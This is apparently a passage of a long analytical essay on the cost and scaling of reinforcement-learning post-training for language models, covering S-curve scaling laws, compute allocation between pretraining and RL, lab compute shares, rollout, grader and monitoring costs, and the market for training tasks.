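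Growing rollouts could have that effect. In R1-Zero's run, the average rollout grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 updates. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the updates. If R1-Zero's rollouts grew steadily, its first 8,000 updates took about 12 times as many tokens as its first 2,000. Accuracy rose by 22 points between update 2,000 and update 8,000, or about 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's charts show a rise of about 16 points per tenfold increase. Two companies with different models got similar slopes, which supports Ord's reading of the charts, at least for AIME problems. It also suggests that the slope depends partly on how long a lab lets its rollouts become.

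Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that using more compute on a larger task shouldn't by itself count as longer thinking. People also take longer over larger tasks, so the essay measures a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same work. Suppose one model costs $1 to run on a task that would cost $100 to have a person do, and the next costs $10 on a task that would cost $1,000. The second model uses ten times as many tokens, but its cost is still 1% of the human cost. By this standard, a model that can do larger tasks at the same fraction of human cost has improved in some way other than by thinking longer, and its higher total cost doesn't show that AI is becoming uneconomic.

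Long thinking can also produce training data, as it did for R1. A lab that trains its next model on the correct solutions pays for the long thinking once, and the next model starts from a higher level. If this keeps working with each new model, some of what Ord counts as a running cost is an investment in training, and the labs that can afford the most thinking also gain the most data. Ord's comparison of finished models can't measure the size of this effect.

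Both sides were arguing from charts that companies had published to advertise products, mostly showing results on a single maths exam. Measuring how performance changes as RL compute keeps growing required training runs that varied one factor at a time.

### A curve with a ceiling

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's performance changes with more RL compute. They did the work largely at Meta, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning, then trained it with RL on about 53,000 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per update. After every 100 updates, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training. It made 16 attempts at each, and its score was the share of attempts that were correct.

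The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

Suppose a model starts at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours (all invented). After 10,000 hours the score is

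0.2 + 0.4 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.40

and after 100,000 hours it is 0.2 + 0.4 ÷ 1.1, or 0.564. The table adds two variations, one with a steeper curve and one with a higher ceiling.

| GPU-hours | A = 0.6, B = 1 | A = 0.6, B = 2 | A = 0.7, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| 100,000 | 0.564 | 0.596 | 0.655 |
| 1 million | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.695 |

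In the first column, going from 100,000 hours to 1 million takes nine times as much compute as all the training before it and adds 0.032 to the score. The steeper curve approaches the same ceiling in fewer hours. With the higher ceiling, the model passes 0.6 after 40,000 hours, a score that a lab with the lower ceiling can't reach however long it trains.

The straight lines in OpenAI's charts are compatible with this, because the middle of an S-curve looks straight on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Ord also took the lines to be the middle of a larger S-curve, in which case we can't tell from them where it levels off.

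Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by forecasting. In their largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and predicted the rest. The fit put the ceiling at 0.645, and the score leveled off near 0.65. A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, implied when fitted to nearly the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem. The forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas Amodei's prediction of January 2025 concerned a factor of a thousand or more.

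### What moved the ceiling and what only saved time

Khatri and colleagues first changed one element at a time in a basic recipe similar to DeepSeek's GRPO. The largest gain they quantify came from computing the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This reduced a mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them, which compute slightly different probabilities for the same token and so distort GRPO's ratio r.

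Replacing the standard clipped objective with MiniMax's CISPO also raised the ceiling considerably. So did two ways of training less on uninformative problems: leaving out groups in which all attempts get the same score, and dropping any problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

Other choices mainly changed how fast performance improved. With a set-up called PipelineRL, the machines that generate rollouts receive each new version of the model immediately and use it to continue unfinished attempts, so they spend less time idle. Performance improved much faster than with the usual set-up, toward nearly the same ceiling. Different ways of scaling the advantages made hardly any difference.

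The researchers then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL. They put each element back to its original setting, one at a time, and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings stayed within the 0.02 margin of error estimated from three identical runs. Going back to the older objective, for example, lowered the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same. The 32-bit fix, which had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in a weaker recipe, made almost no difference to it in ScaleRL, presumably because the other changes deal with the same instability. The fix did help again in a larger model. A finding that a choice affects the ceiling or the speed therefore holds only for the recipe in which it was tested.

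The ceiling moved more reliably when the researchers gave the model more to work with.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batches of 512 rollouts instead of 768 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batches of 2,048 rollouts | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
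| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Larger batches and longer rollouts made training about four times slower to reach its midpoint, and they seemed like poor choices at low budgets. The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Here a better base model substituted for RL spending, and no amount of RL would have brought the small model to the larger model's level.

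These runs were also nearly finished. With the fitted values for ScaleRL, the model has made

1 ÷ (1 + (2,542 ÷ 16,000)^1.92) ≈ 97%

of its possible gain after 16,000 GPU-hours. The run with large batches reaches about 98% at 100,000 hours. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, that is $80,000 for the first and $500,000 for the second. With one small model and one set of maths problems, then, a lab runs out of improvement to buy long before it has spent Amodei's "hundreds of millions". To spend more usefully, it needs a larger model, longer tasks, more problems or a better method. The method is the cheapest of these to copy. Both CISPO and the 32-bit fix came from MiniMax's public report on M1, and Khatri and colleagues have now published the whole recipe.

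The ceiling applies to scores on 1,000 problems from the same collection as the training set, so it doesn't measure how capable a model can become in general. AIME scores rose along with the main score in the big run, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the main score kept improving. A joint run on maths and code produced a clean curve for each, which suggests that the S-shape isn't peculiar to maths. The researchers left tasks in which an agent uses tools over many steps for later work.

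### Dividing a budget within RL

A lab with a fixed RL budget also has to decide what to spend it on. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count the budget in rollouts and split it into three parts:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 32 problems per update, 16 attempts per problem and 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. With 512 attempts per problem, the same number of rollouts would have been enough for only 325 updates.

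Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours to look for the best split, using three open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For their main experiments, they classed maths problems as "easy" if the starting model solved them 30–60% of the time and "hard" if it solved them at most 6.25% of the time.

The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. More attempts slowed a model's early improvement but let it improve further in the end. With 32 easy problems per update, the best number levelled off at 512, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further gain. On hard problems it levelled off at a lower number, because extra attempts are wasted on problems the model never solves, and the compute does more good as additional updates on problems it sometimes solves.

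Extra attempts on easy problems mostly made the model more reliable, raising the share it solved four times out of four, while on hard problems they mostly widened the range it could solve at all. More attempts also kept progress more even across problems. When a model trains on many problems together, an update that helps with one can make it worse at another, and in runs with few attempts, some "easy" problems ended up with a success rate near zero.

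The number of problems per update, B_p, mattered less than n, especially on the easy set. Varying n changed the score by 9.2% on the easy set and 3.1% on the hard set, while varying B_p changed it by 1.9% and 2.2%.

Khatri and colleagues had found that n, the number of attempts, had almost no effect, but they tested only 8 to 32 attempts with a fixed batch size, while Cheng and colleagues tested up to 2,048 and let the batch grow. The results probably conflict only because the two groups tested different ranges of n.

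The levelling off is the important result for a lab with a lot of money. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the fixed model and the fixed set of problems. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, it came earlier, with the best n falling from 512 to 256, and a higher n made the model worse on new problems. Training only on problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row made it much worse at easy ones, though mixing in easy problems mostly prevented this. A bigger RL budget therefore needs more and better-chosen problems, as Epoch AI and Nesov had suspected in 2025.

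### A joint law for pretraining and RL

The S-curve describes what RL does to a given model, but a lab also chooses how good that model is before RL begins. Measuring the trade-off between pretraining and RL requires pretraining many models and running RL on each. This would be far too expensive with large language models, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

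Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. The models' vocabulary had only 81 tokens, and each move took four of them, for the piece, the starting square, the destination and any special feature such as check. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to "think" by writing out several possible continuations before choosing a move. For RL, they used chess puzzles with a single best line of play. A model scored 1 if it found every move and 0 otherwise, and the researchers trained it on these scores with the GRPO algorithm, using eight attempts per puzzle. Their main analysis compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL across four model sizes.

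Most of the runs were too short to show a ceiling, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the rising part of each curve and looked for a formula that predicted all the lines from the pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves on one attempt, L is its pretraining loss, N is its number of parameters, T is its number of pretraining tokens, and C is the RL compute. C_ref is a reference point of 10²⁰ FLOP. f(L) is the value of R at that reference point, and g(N, T) is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

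A better base model helps in both places. With the published values, rounded,

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

so a model with a loss of 0.50 scores about 24% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and a model with a loss of 0.45 scores about 43%. The slope g also rises with pretraining. Ten times more pretraining data adds about 1.7 points to the gain from every later tenfold increase in RL. A tenfold increase in parameters adds roughly 0.4 to 1.4 points.

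If each tenfold increase in RL compute added 5 points to the weaker of those two models' score (an invented figure), making up the 19-point difference would take 3.8 tenfold increases, or about 6,000 times as much RL compute. The formula isn't reliable over so wide a range, but the estimate gives an idea of how much RL compute it takes to make up for a weaker base model.

Better pretraining also seems to raise the ceiling on RL performance. Only the smallest models in the comparison, with 20 million parameters, had RL curves that had begun to flatten, so Shen and colleagues could fit S-curves to them. Across ten models of this size with different amounts of pretraining, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and the models with the lowest loss had the highest ceilings.

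The formula predicts well within the range of the experiments. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 1 point if they used the model's measured loss and 2 points if they also predicted the loss. When they left out all runs of the largest model (680 million parameters) and predicted them from the three smaller sizes, the error grew to almost 5 points.

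### The best share for RL

Shen and colleagues used this law and a standard formula for pretraining loss to work out the best way to divide any compute budget between pretraining and RL. Nearly all of a small budget should go to pretraining, because RL accomplishes little when it starts from a weak model. As the budget grows, extra pretraining reduces the loss less and less, and RL becomes the better use of additional compute.

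In the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% of total compute as the budget increased. When a lab can also choose the best model size for its budget, the best RL share under the fitted law is about 20% if that size is 50 million parameters and about 28% if it is 680 million. Missing the best share by a little makes almost no difference to the result.

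As the budget grows, the best share to spend on RL rises, but so does the best amount of pretraining. A lab that kept its base model fixed and put all new money into RL would soon move away from the best allocation, as would a lab that put it all into pretraining. This qualifies the choice between pretraining and RL posed in the arguments of 2025.

The shares are percentages of FLOP rather than dollars. If RL uses chips half as efficiently as pretraining, the midpoint of Denain and Wu's assumptions, RL that uses 28% of the FLOP accounts for 44% of the cost. To get the best result for its money, a lab should then do somewhat less RL than the law's optimum.

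The best share of compute for RL also depends on what the lab wants. In every run, RL raised the score for a single attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the proportion of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it. More pretraining was often a better way to raise that proportion. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in language models. In chess, researchers can investigate the cause by looking up the probability that a model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes did more than sharpen existing preferences, bringing a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, which partly cancelled out the gain.

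### How far a chess result carries over

To check whether the main pattern held in ordinary text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical material, saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and ran RL on maths problems starting from these versions. As in chess, versions with a lower loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. They tested only one model size and did not look for the best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL, so the evidence for a rising RL share comes only from chess.

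The numbers will probably differ for language. Chess has a vocabulary of 81 tokens, perfect scoring and no need for knowledge of the world. Extra data also lowers pretraining loss much faster in chess, where the exponent on data in the loss formula is 0.68, compared with about 0.28 for language. The best RL share depends directly on how quickly the gains from pretraining shrink. The team also left out a fine-tuning setting that helps models handle longer texts. This hurt small models most and may have distorted the comparison between sizes.

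*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, supports the general picture with another controlled experiment. RL added abilities that showed up even when the models had 128 attempts, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability. For the same total compute, combining RL with mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and RL, did better than RL alone. That fits MiniMax's decision to spend several times more on continued pretraining than on RL for M1.

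The direction of these results therefore seems safer to carry over to language models than the 28%. The chess law covers total budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 500,000 times that limit by Epoch AI's estimate. Over that range, a slowly rising share could approach 100% or level off anywhere below it. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their figures as predictions for language models.

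## 2026, where frontier labs' reinforcement-learning money goes

In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL rose with the budget and reached about 28%. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to use a much larger share. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, including RL, took 5% of the two companies' combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the fourth quarter of 2026. Lambert showed SemiAnalysis's chart in his November talk as evidence that post-training now takes most of a frontier lab's compute.

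| Share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and RL | 5% | 55% |
| Everything else, including use by customers | 28% | 38% |

Outside analysts produced all of these numbers. The last column is partly a projection, because Lambert gave his talk little more than halfway through the fourth quarter.

Pretraining's share fell by nine tenths, but the amount of pretraining probably didn't fall. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At threefold a year, the two companies' total would have grown about 20-fold over the period, with pretraining doubling and post-training growing more than 200-fold.

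Epoch AI and Ord had both warned that scaling up RL would require much more total compute once RL took a large share of a lab's compute. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, the two labs have reached that point. In early 2024, a tenfold increase in post-training would have raised their total compute by 45%. At the late-2026 shares, it would raise the total sixfold. Using every chip the labs have for post-training would increase it only by a factor of 1.8.

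### What counts as post-training

The 55% covers everything the two companies run in a quarter, including experiments and models they never release, so it isn't the RL share of any one model. The 28% from chess, by contrast, is about how to divide the compute for a single model. A lab can also pretrain a base model once and use it for several rounds of RL, as OpenAI reportedly did from o1 to GPT-5. This lowers pretraining's share of the total even if each base model costs as much as before.

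The category may also include much besides RL, such as supervised fine-tuning, distillation and the generation of training data. Mid-training is especially hard to classify because it uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but labs do it partly to prepare a model for RL. Kourabi and Patel report that labs also use it to train on rollouts saved from earlier RL runs. Meta used 1 trillion tokens of mid-training for a recent coding model, and Kourabi and Patel expect OpenAI uses five to ten times as much. Counting mid-training as post-training therefore makes the figure for pretraining noticeably smaller.

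### Anthropic's own numbers

Anthropic has published two sets of figures that bear on the estimate, the first in its filing for a stock-market listing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. SemiAnalysis allots 38% to everything except training in late 2026, for Anthropic and OpenAI together. The two are compatible, allowing for the different periods and OpenAI's many free users.

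SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, also seems to assume a figure of about 40%. In a remark quoted by The AI Corner, he asks whether a lab earning $60–70 million per megawatt would still "allocate 40% to inference" (running finished models) or use the chips to build better ones. His remark doesn't confirm the chart, because both come from the same firm.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the second set of figures. It covers how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6% of the compute for AI R&D went to safety research in the week of 13–20 July. Within the part of R&D that AI carried out, the safety share was about 12%.

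Anthropic considers these shares conservative because it did not count work that improves both safety and capability, or the compute for the classifiers that screen its models' use. But the shares can't test SemiAnalysis' estimate, because pretraining and RL both fall mostly outside the safety category. A single week would also be a poor sample, since labs pretrain in long bursts and the split between pretraining and RL could look very different a month later.

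According to the disclosure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Agents that write code and run experiments use a lot of compute, which doesn't fit the usual categories of pretraining, RL and serving customers. If SemiAnalysis counts this compute as post-training, some of the rise to 55% reflects researchers' use of AI tools.

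Better figures may come if Anthropic agrees to publish a split between pretraining and RL. The company calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessors have, which could let them check the published split.

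### Final runs are a small part of the bill

Epoch AI has better evidence on a related question, how much of a lab's R&D compute goes into the models it releases. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only about $500 million of it on final training runs. In March 2026, Denain and Wu checked whether the same pattern held at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Both had listed in Hong Kong in January, and their listing documents gave their spending on R&D compute.

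Denain and Wu matched each company's spending over one year to the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model months before it comes out. They estimated the FLOP for each model's final run, including pretraining and post-training, and converted it to dollars using chip speed, utilisation and hourly price. Since they didn't know the utilisation or the price, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

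| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video generator Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total. Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high because its R&D figure includes only rented computing, not the cost of its own machines.

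These figures are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently. During experiments, jobs fail, researchers stop to fix bugs, and machines sit idle between tests.

Most of the rest is spent on working out what to do in the final run. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes this at Anthropic, where researchers ask whether an experiment's answer will help make Claude smarter. Results that meet this test go to the people who decide on the big training runs. They want to reduce uncertainty before they commit compute.

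Anthropic's 2026 figures suggest that the pattern still holds at the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports a statement by the company's chief science officer that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. On H800s at $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million at 25% utilisation and $560 million at 10%. Anthropic's R&D took more than half of its $8.9 billion bill, or at least $4.45 billion in six months. One final run at the limit would be 5–13% of that. (Anthropic uses other chips and pays other prices, so this is only a rough check.)

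The price of one RL run can be a poor guide to a lab's total spending on R&D compute. MiniMax's reported $534,700 for M1's RL was 0.4% of what it spent on R&D compute that year. Adding the roughly $3.9 million of continued pretraining raises the share to 3%. The $534,700 is the cost of repeating the run with the base model, the training problems and a working recipe already in hand.

That price still matters, because a competitor may have all of those things. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending is exploration, a company that learns what worked at the frontier could copy the result for a fraction of the cost. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax does, which fits Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu don't think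 the evidence settles the matter, because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

### Rollouts that last an hour

Copying saves a lab money on experiments but not on the RL run itself. The cost of that run has risen steeply since DeepSeek-R1, mainly because the tasks have changed. Lambert's talk includes Microsoft AI's measurements of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. A turn is one round in which the model does something, such as running a command, and gets a response.

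| Type of task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

DeepSeek trained R1 almost entirely on single-turn tasks, such as maths, science and competitive coding. Lambert, who doesn't consider Microsoft AI a frontier lab, expects frontier labs to train on tasks that last hours or days.

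Long tasks have to run side by side, or training would take years. To finish 100,000 software rollouts in a day at 93 minutes each, a lab needs

100,000 × 93 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 6,500 running at any moment

each with its own copy of the code and the software to test it. Kourabi and Patel report that labs such as the developer of Kimi can run more than 10,000 environments at once. A university group that could repeat R1-Zero's training on rented GPUs would have to build all of this first.

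The number of tokens in a rollout matters even more than the time it takes. Lambert thinks that rollouts of an hour or more probably run to millions of tokens. At $2.20 per million tokens, the figure for the hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would cost about $11.7 million if each ran to a million tokens, and proportionally more or less if they were longer or shorter.

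| Tokens per rollout | Cost per rollout | Cost of 5.3 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.02 | $120,000 |
| 100,000 | $0.22 | $1.2 million |
| 2 million | $4.40 | $23 million |

The bottom row could be too high, because many of an agent's tokens are files and test results that it reads, and reading a token costs less than generating one. It could also be too low, because each token takes more computation as the text before it gets longer.

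Long rollouts also take up memory. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Suppose a group of chips has 600 GB of memory left after loading the model, and each 10,000 tokens of a rollout take up 1 GB (invented figures). The chips can generate 600 rollouts of 10,000 tokens at once, but only 30 rollouts of 200,000 tokens. Rollouts generated together share the time spent loading the model's weights, so each token costs more when fewer rollouts fit in memory.

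Labs recover some of the loss through engineering. Kourabi and Patel report that a lab can make twice as many updates in the same time if it updates the model before rollouts finish. They also think Amazon's Trainium chips suit Anthropic's RL because memory is the bottleneck and Amazon buys memory cheaply. Both savings favour labs with strong engineers or a large supplier, although the first method is public.

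### Graders and monitors

DeepSeek scored most of R1's training with simple rules that cost almost nothing to run. Labs can't use such rules to judge whether a legal memo is sound or a slide deck is clear. For tasks like these, they have experts write a rubric listing what a good answer must do, and a language model grades the rollout against it.

Reading a rollout takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while generating it and training on it takes a total of 8. A grader as large as the model being trained would therefore add about 25% to the FLOP if it read each rollout once. Five such graders voting on every rollout would use more FLOP than generation and training combined. A smaller grader, or one that reads only the final answer, uses far less compute but is presumably easier to fool.

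Labs also pay to monitor their models. In August 2026, after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI published an estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference it covers. Generation took 50–76% of the time in the RL systems that *TAILROLL* measured. If a lab monitored every rollout at OpenAI's rate, an RL run would cost roughly 10–15% more. That is a modest increase, and a lab that cared less about safety could avoid it by not monitoring.

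### Many specialists, one model

Until 2025, developers usually took one model through a series of training stages. In the newer recipe, they distil several specialist models into one. Lambert traces this recipe to MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that now use it.

Each specialist starts as a copy of the same fine-tuned model and trains in its own field, such as maths or web research. In the last stage, a new copy of the starting model attempts tasks from all the fields. For each attempt, the specialist in that field computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the new model's probabilities toward the specialist's. This stage needs far fewer rollouts than training the specialists did, because the new model learns from every token, whereas RL gives one score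 per rollout.

Training ten specialists can cost less than ten times as much as training one general model, because a developer that splits the same tasks among them may run about the same total number of rollouts. Each team can also work on its field without spoiling another's results. Costs still rise because each specialist needs its own experiments to find settings that work, and because separate teams make it easy to add fields. Lambert's list of recipes has three stages for 2022, and by 2026 a developer goes through most of those stages once for every specialist.

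### Buying tasks

Labs pay for tasks as well as for the compute to train on them. The most solid public figures come from the companies that sell data. Scale AI, then one of the largest, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, about 60% higher. Analysts' totals for the whole market are at least as uncertain.

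The largest such total comes from SemiAnalysis, in a podcast the firm recorded in July 2026. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese account of the podcast, reports that the frontier labs' combined budgets for RL data will total well over $10 billion this year. It also reports that labs pay more than $10,000 for a single top-quality software-engineering task, the kind that takes an engineer a whole day to design. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a range of $200 to $2,000. The higher price applies only to the best coding tasks, so it may be a poor guide to the average.

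Kourabi and Patel describe the website replicas that OpenAI bought for about $20,000 each as one-time purchases that can be reused for later models. They also describe how the biggest buyers differ. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think it wants many sellers to compete so that prices fall. OpenAI buys from fewer companies but spends more overall, and is hiring its own staff to avoid paying the sellers' margins. Google already owns software that others have to imitate, such as Docs and Sheets, and can see how hundreds of millions of people use it.

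A market like this can also help smaller labs. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, a data company with annual revenue of around $1 billion, sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments contributed greatly to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper local competitors. Exclusive contracts can hurt smaller labs by reserving the best environments for whoever paid for them.

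Some tasks take hardly any human work to create. SWE-rebench, a public collection, started from 450,000 proposed changes to open-source Python projects. Software selected the ones that fixed a described problem and came with tests, and a language model worked out how to install each project. A task was kept only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes. SWE-smith uses a model to insert bugs into working code, so a developer can create as many tasks as it wants, though they may be less realistic.

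DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub. Buying that many at Barber and Denain's prices would have cost between $5 million and $49 million, while the compute for all of V3.2's post-training cost at least about $530,000. A lab without much money can avoid most of the cost of software tasks because millions of worked examples and their tests are already public. Most office work has no equivalent, and laboratory science has the added cost of experiments. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one problem would cost $32,000, excluding compute.

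### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang argue that labs already spend more on data from people than on compute. They added up the 2024 revenues of the main data-labelling companies and compared the total with the reported training costs of leading models from that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The data cost 3.1 times as much as the compute.

The ratio of data cost to compute cost is much higher in their two case studies. MiniMax trained M1 with RL on about 140,000 samples. If a person had written each one at $100, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of compute and 600 examples. At the same price, those examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute. Zhu and Kang note that even if their prices are ten times too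 high, the data still costs more than the compute in both cases.

The $100 price is an assumption, though, and for M1 so is the idea that people wrote the samples. Zhu and Kang say the figure would not apply to data distilled from another model. It would not apply to tasks made by software either. They also report that spending on data grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024. Total spending can't have grown that much, because Scale AI's revenue alone would then imply that the whole industry had earned only tens of millions of dollars in 2023. The number is presumably an average of the companies' growth rates, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor, which grew very fast, accounts for most of it.

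A larger problem is what they count as compute, which is only the final training runs. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If other labs were similar, data that cost 3.1 times as much as the final runs cost

3.1 × 9.6% ≈ 30%

of all R&D compute. On that basis compute was still about three times as expensive as data.

The conclusion is similar for 2026. Suppose Anthropic accounts for a third of the $10 billion that SemiAnalysis reports (an invented share that is probably too high). It would then spend $3.3 billion on data this year, while its R&D compute spending ran at an annual rate of at least $8.9 billion in the first half. So Zhu and Kang are probably right that a lab spends more on data than on its final training run, but wrong if their title is read as covering all of a lab's compute spending.

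### Is frontier post-training moving out of reach?

Lambert has worked on the post-training of open models since 2023, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. In November he judged that "complete" frontier post-training was rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, and he compared the situation to pretraining at the beginning of 2023. He thinks the problem can be solved with a lot of funding and commitment, but he heads a research organisation, Trillium Labs, and so has reason to want that funding.

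The figures support his view for universities and small research groups. A well-funded academic project could have paid for DeepSeek's $294,000 of post-training in January 2025. By the rough calculation above, the same number of rollouts on agent tasks could cost $23 million, excluding graders, environments and failed attempts, and no research grant of ordinary size would cover that.

For companies, the case is less clear. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its R&D compute in a year, and Z.ai spent at least $216 million. Each figure is a few percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent the year before, yet both companies released strong open-weight models. Their spending predates most of the rise in rollout length, so it may understate what the same work costs now, but it shows that a follower can skip much of the exploration. SemiAnalysis' 55% can't settle the question, because it measures what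 two very rich companies choose to spend. If half of that buys the last few points of improvement, as the S-shaped curves would suggest, a lab content to be slightly behind needs to spend much less.

Lambert's word "complete" matters because narrower post-training costs less. Kourabi and Patel report that Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, have post-trained competitive coding models without a frontier lab's resources, using data from their own users. Start-ups also train small open-weight models for single business tasks, at about a fifth of what OpenAI charges for a similar service. Post-training a model for every field at once has become expensive, since each field needs its own environments, graders and experiments.

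The comparison with 2023 also suggests that labs may not have to pay the whole cost themselves. Pretraining a leading model stayed expensive, but companies that could afford it began to give their base models away, so Nvidia could build on Llama 3.1 405B without paying for it. Developers who release open-weight reasoning models likewise give away the results of their RL training.

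## 2026, developers who start from another company's open model

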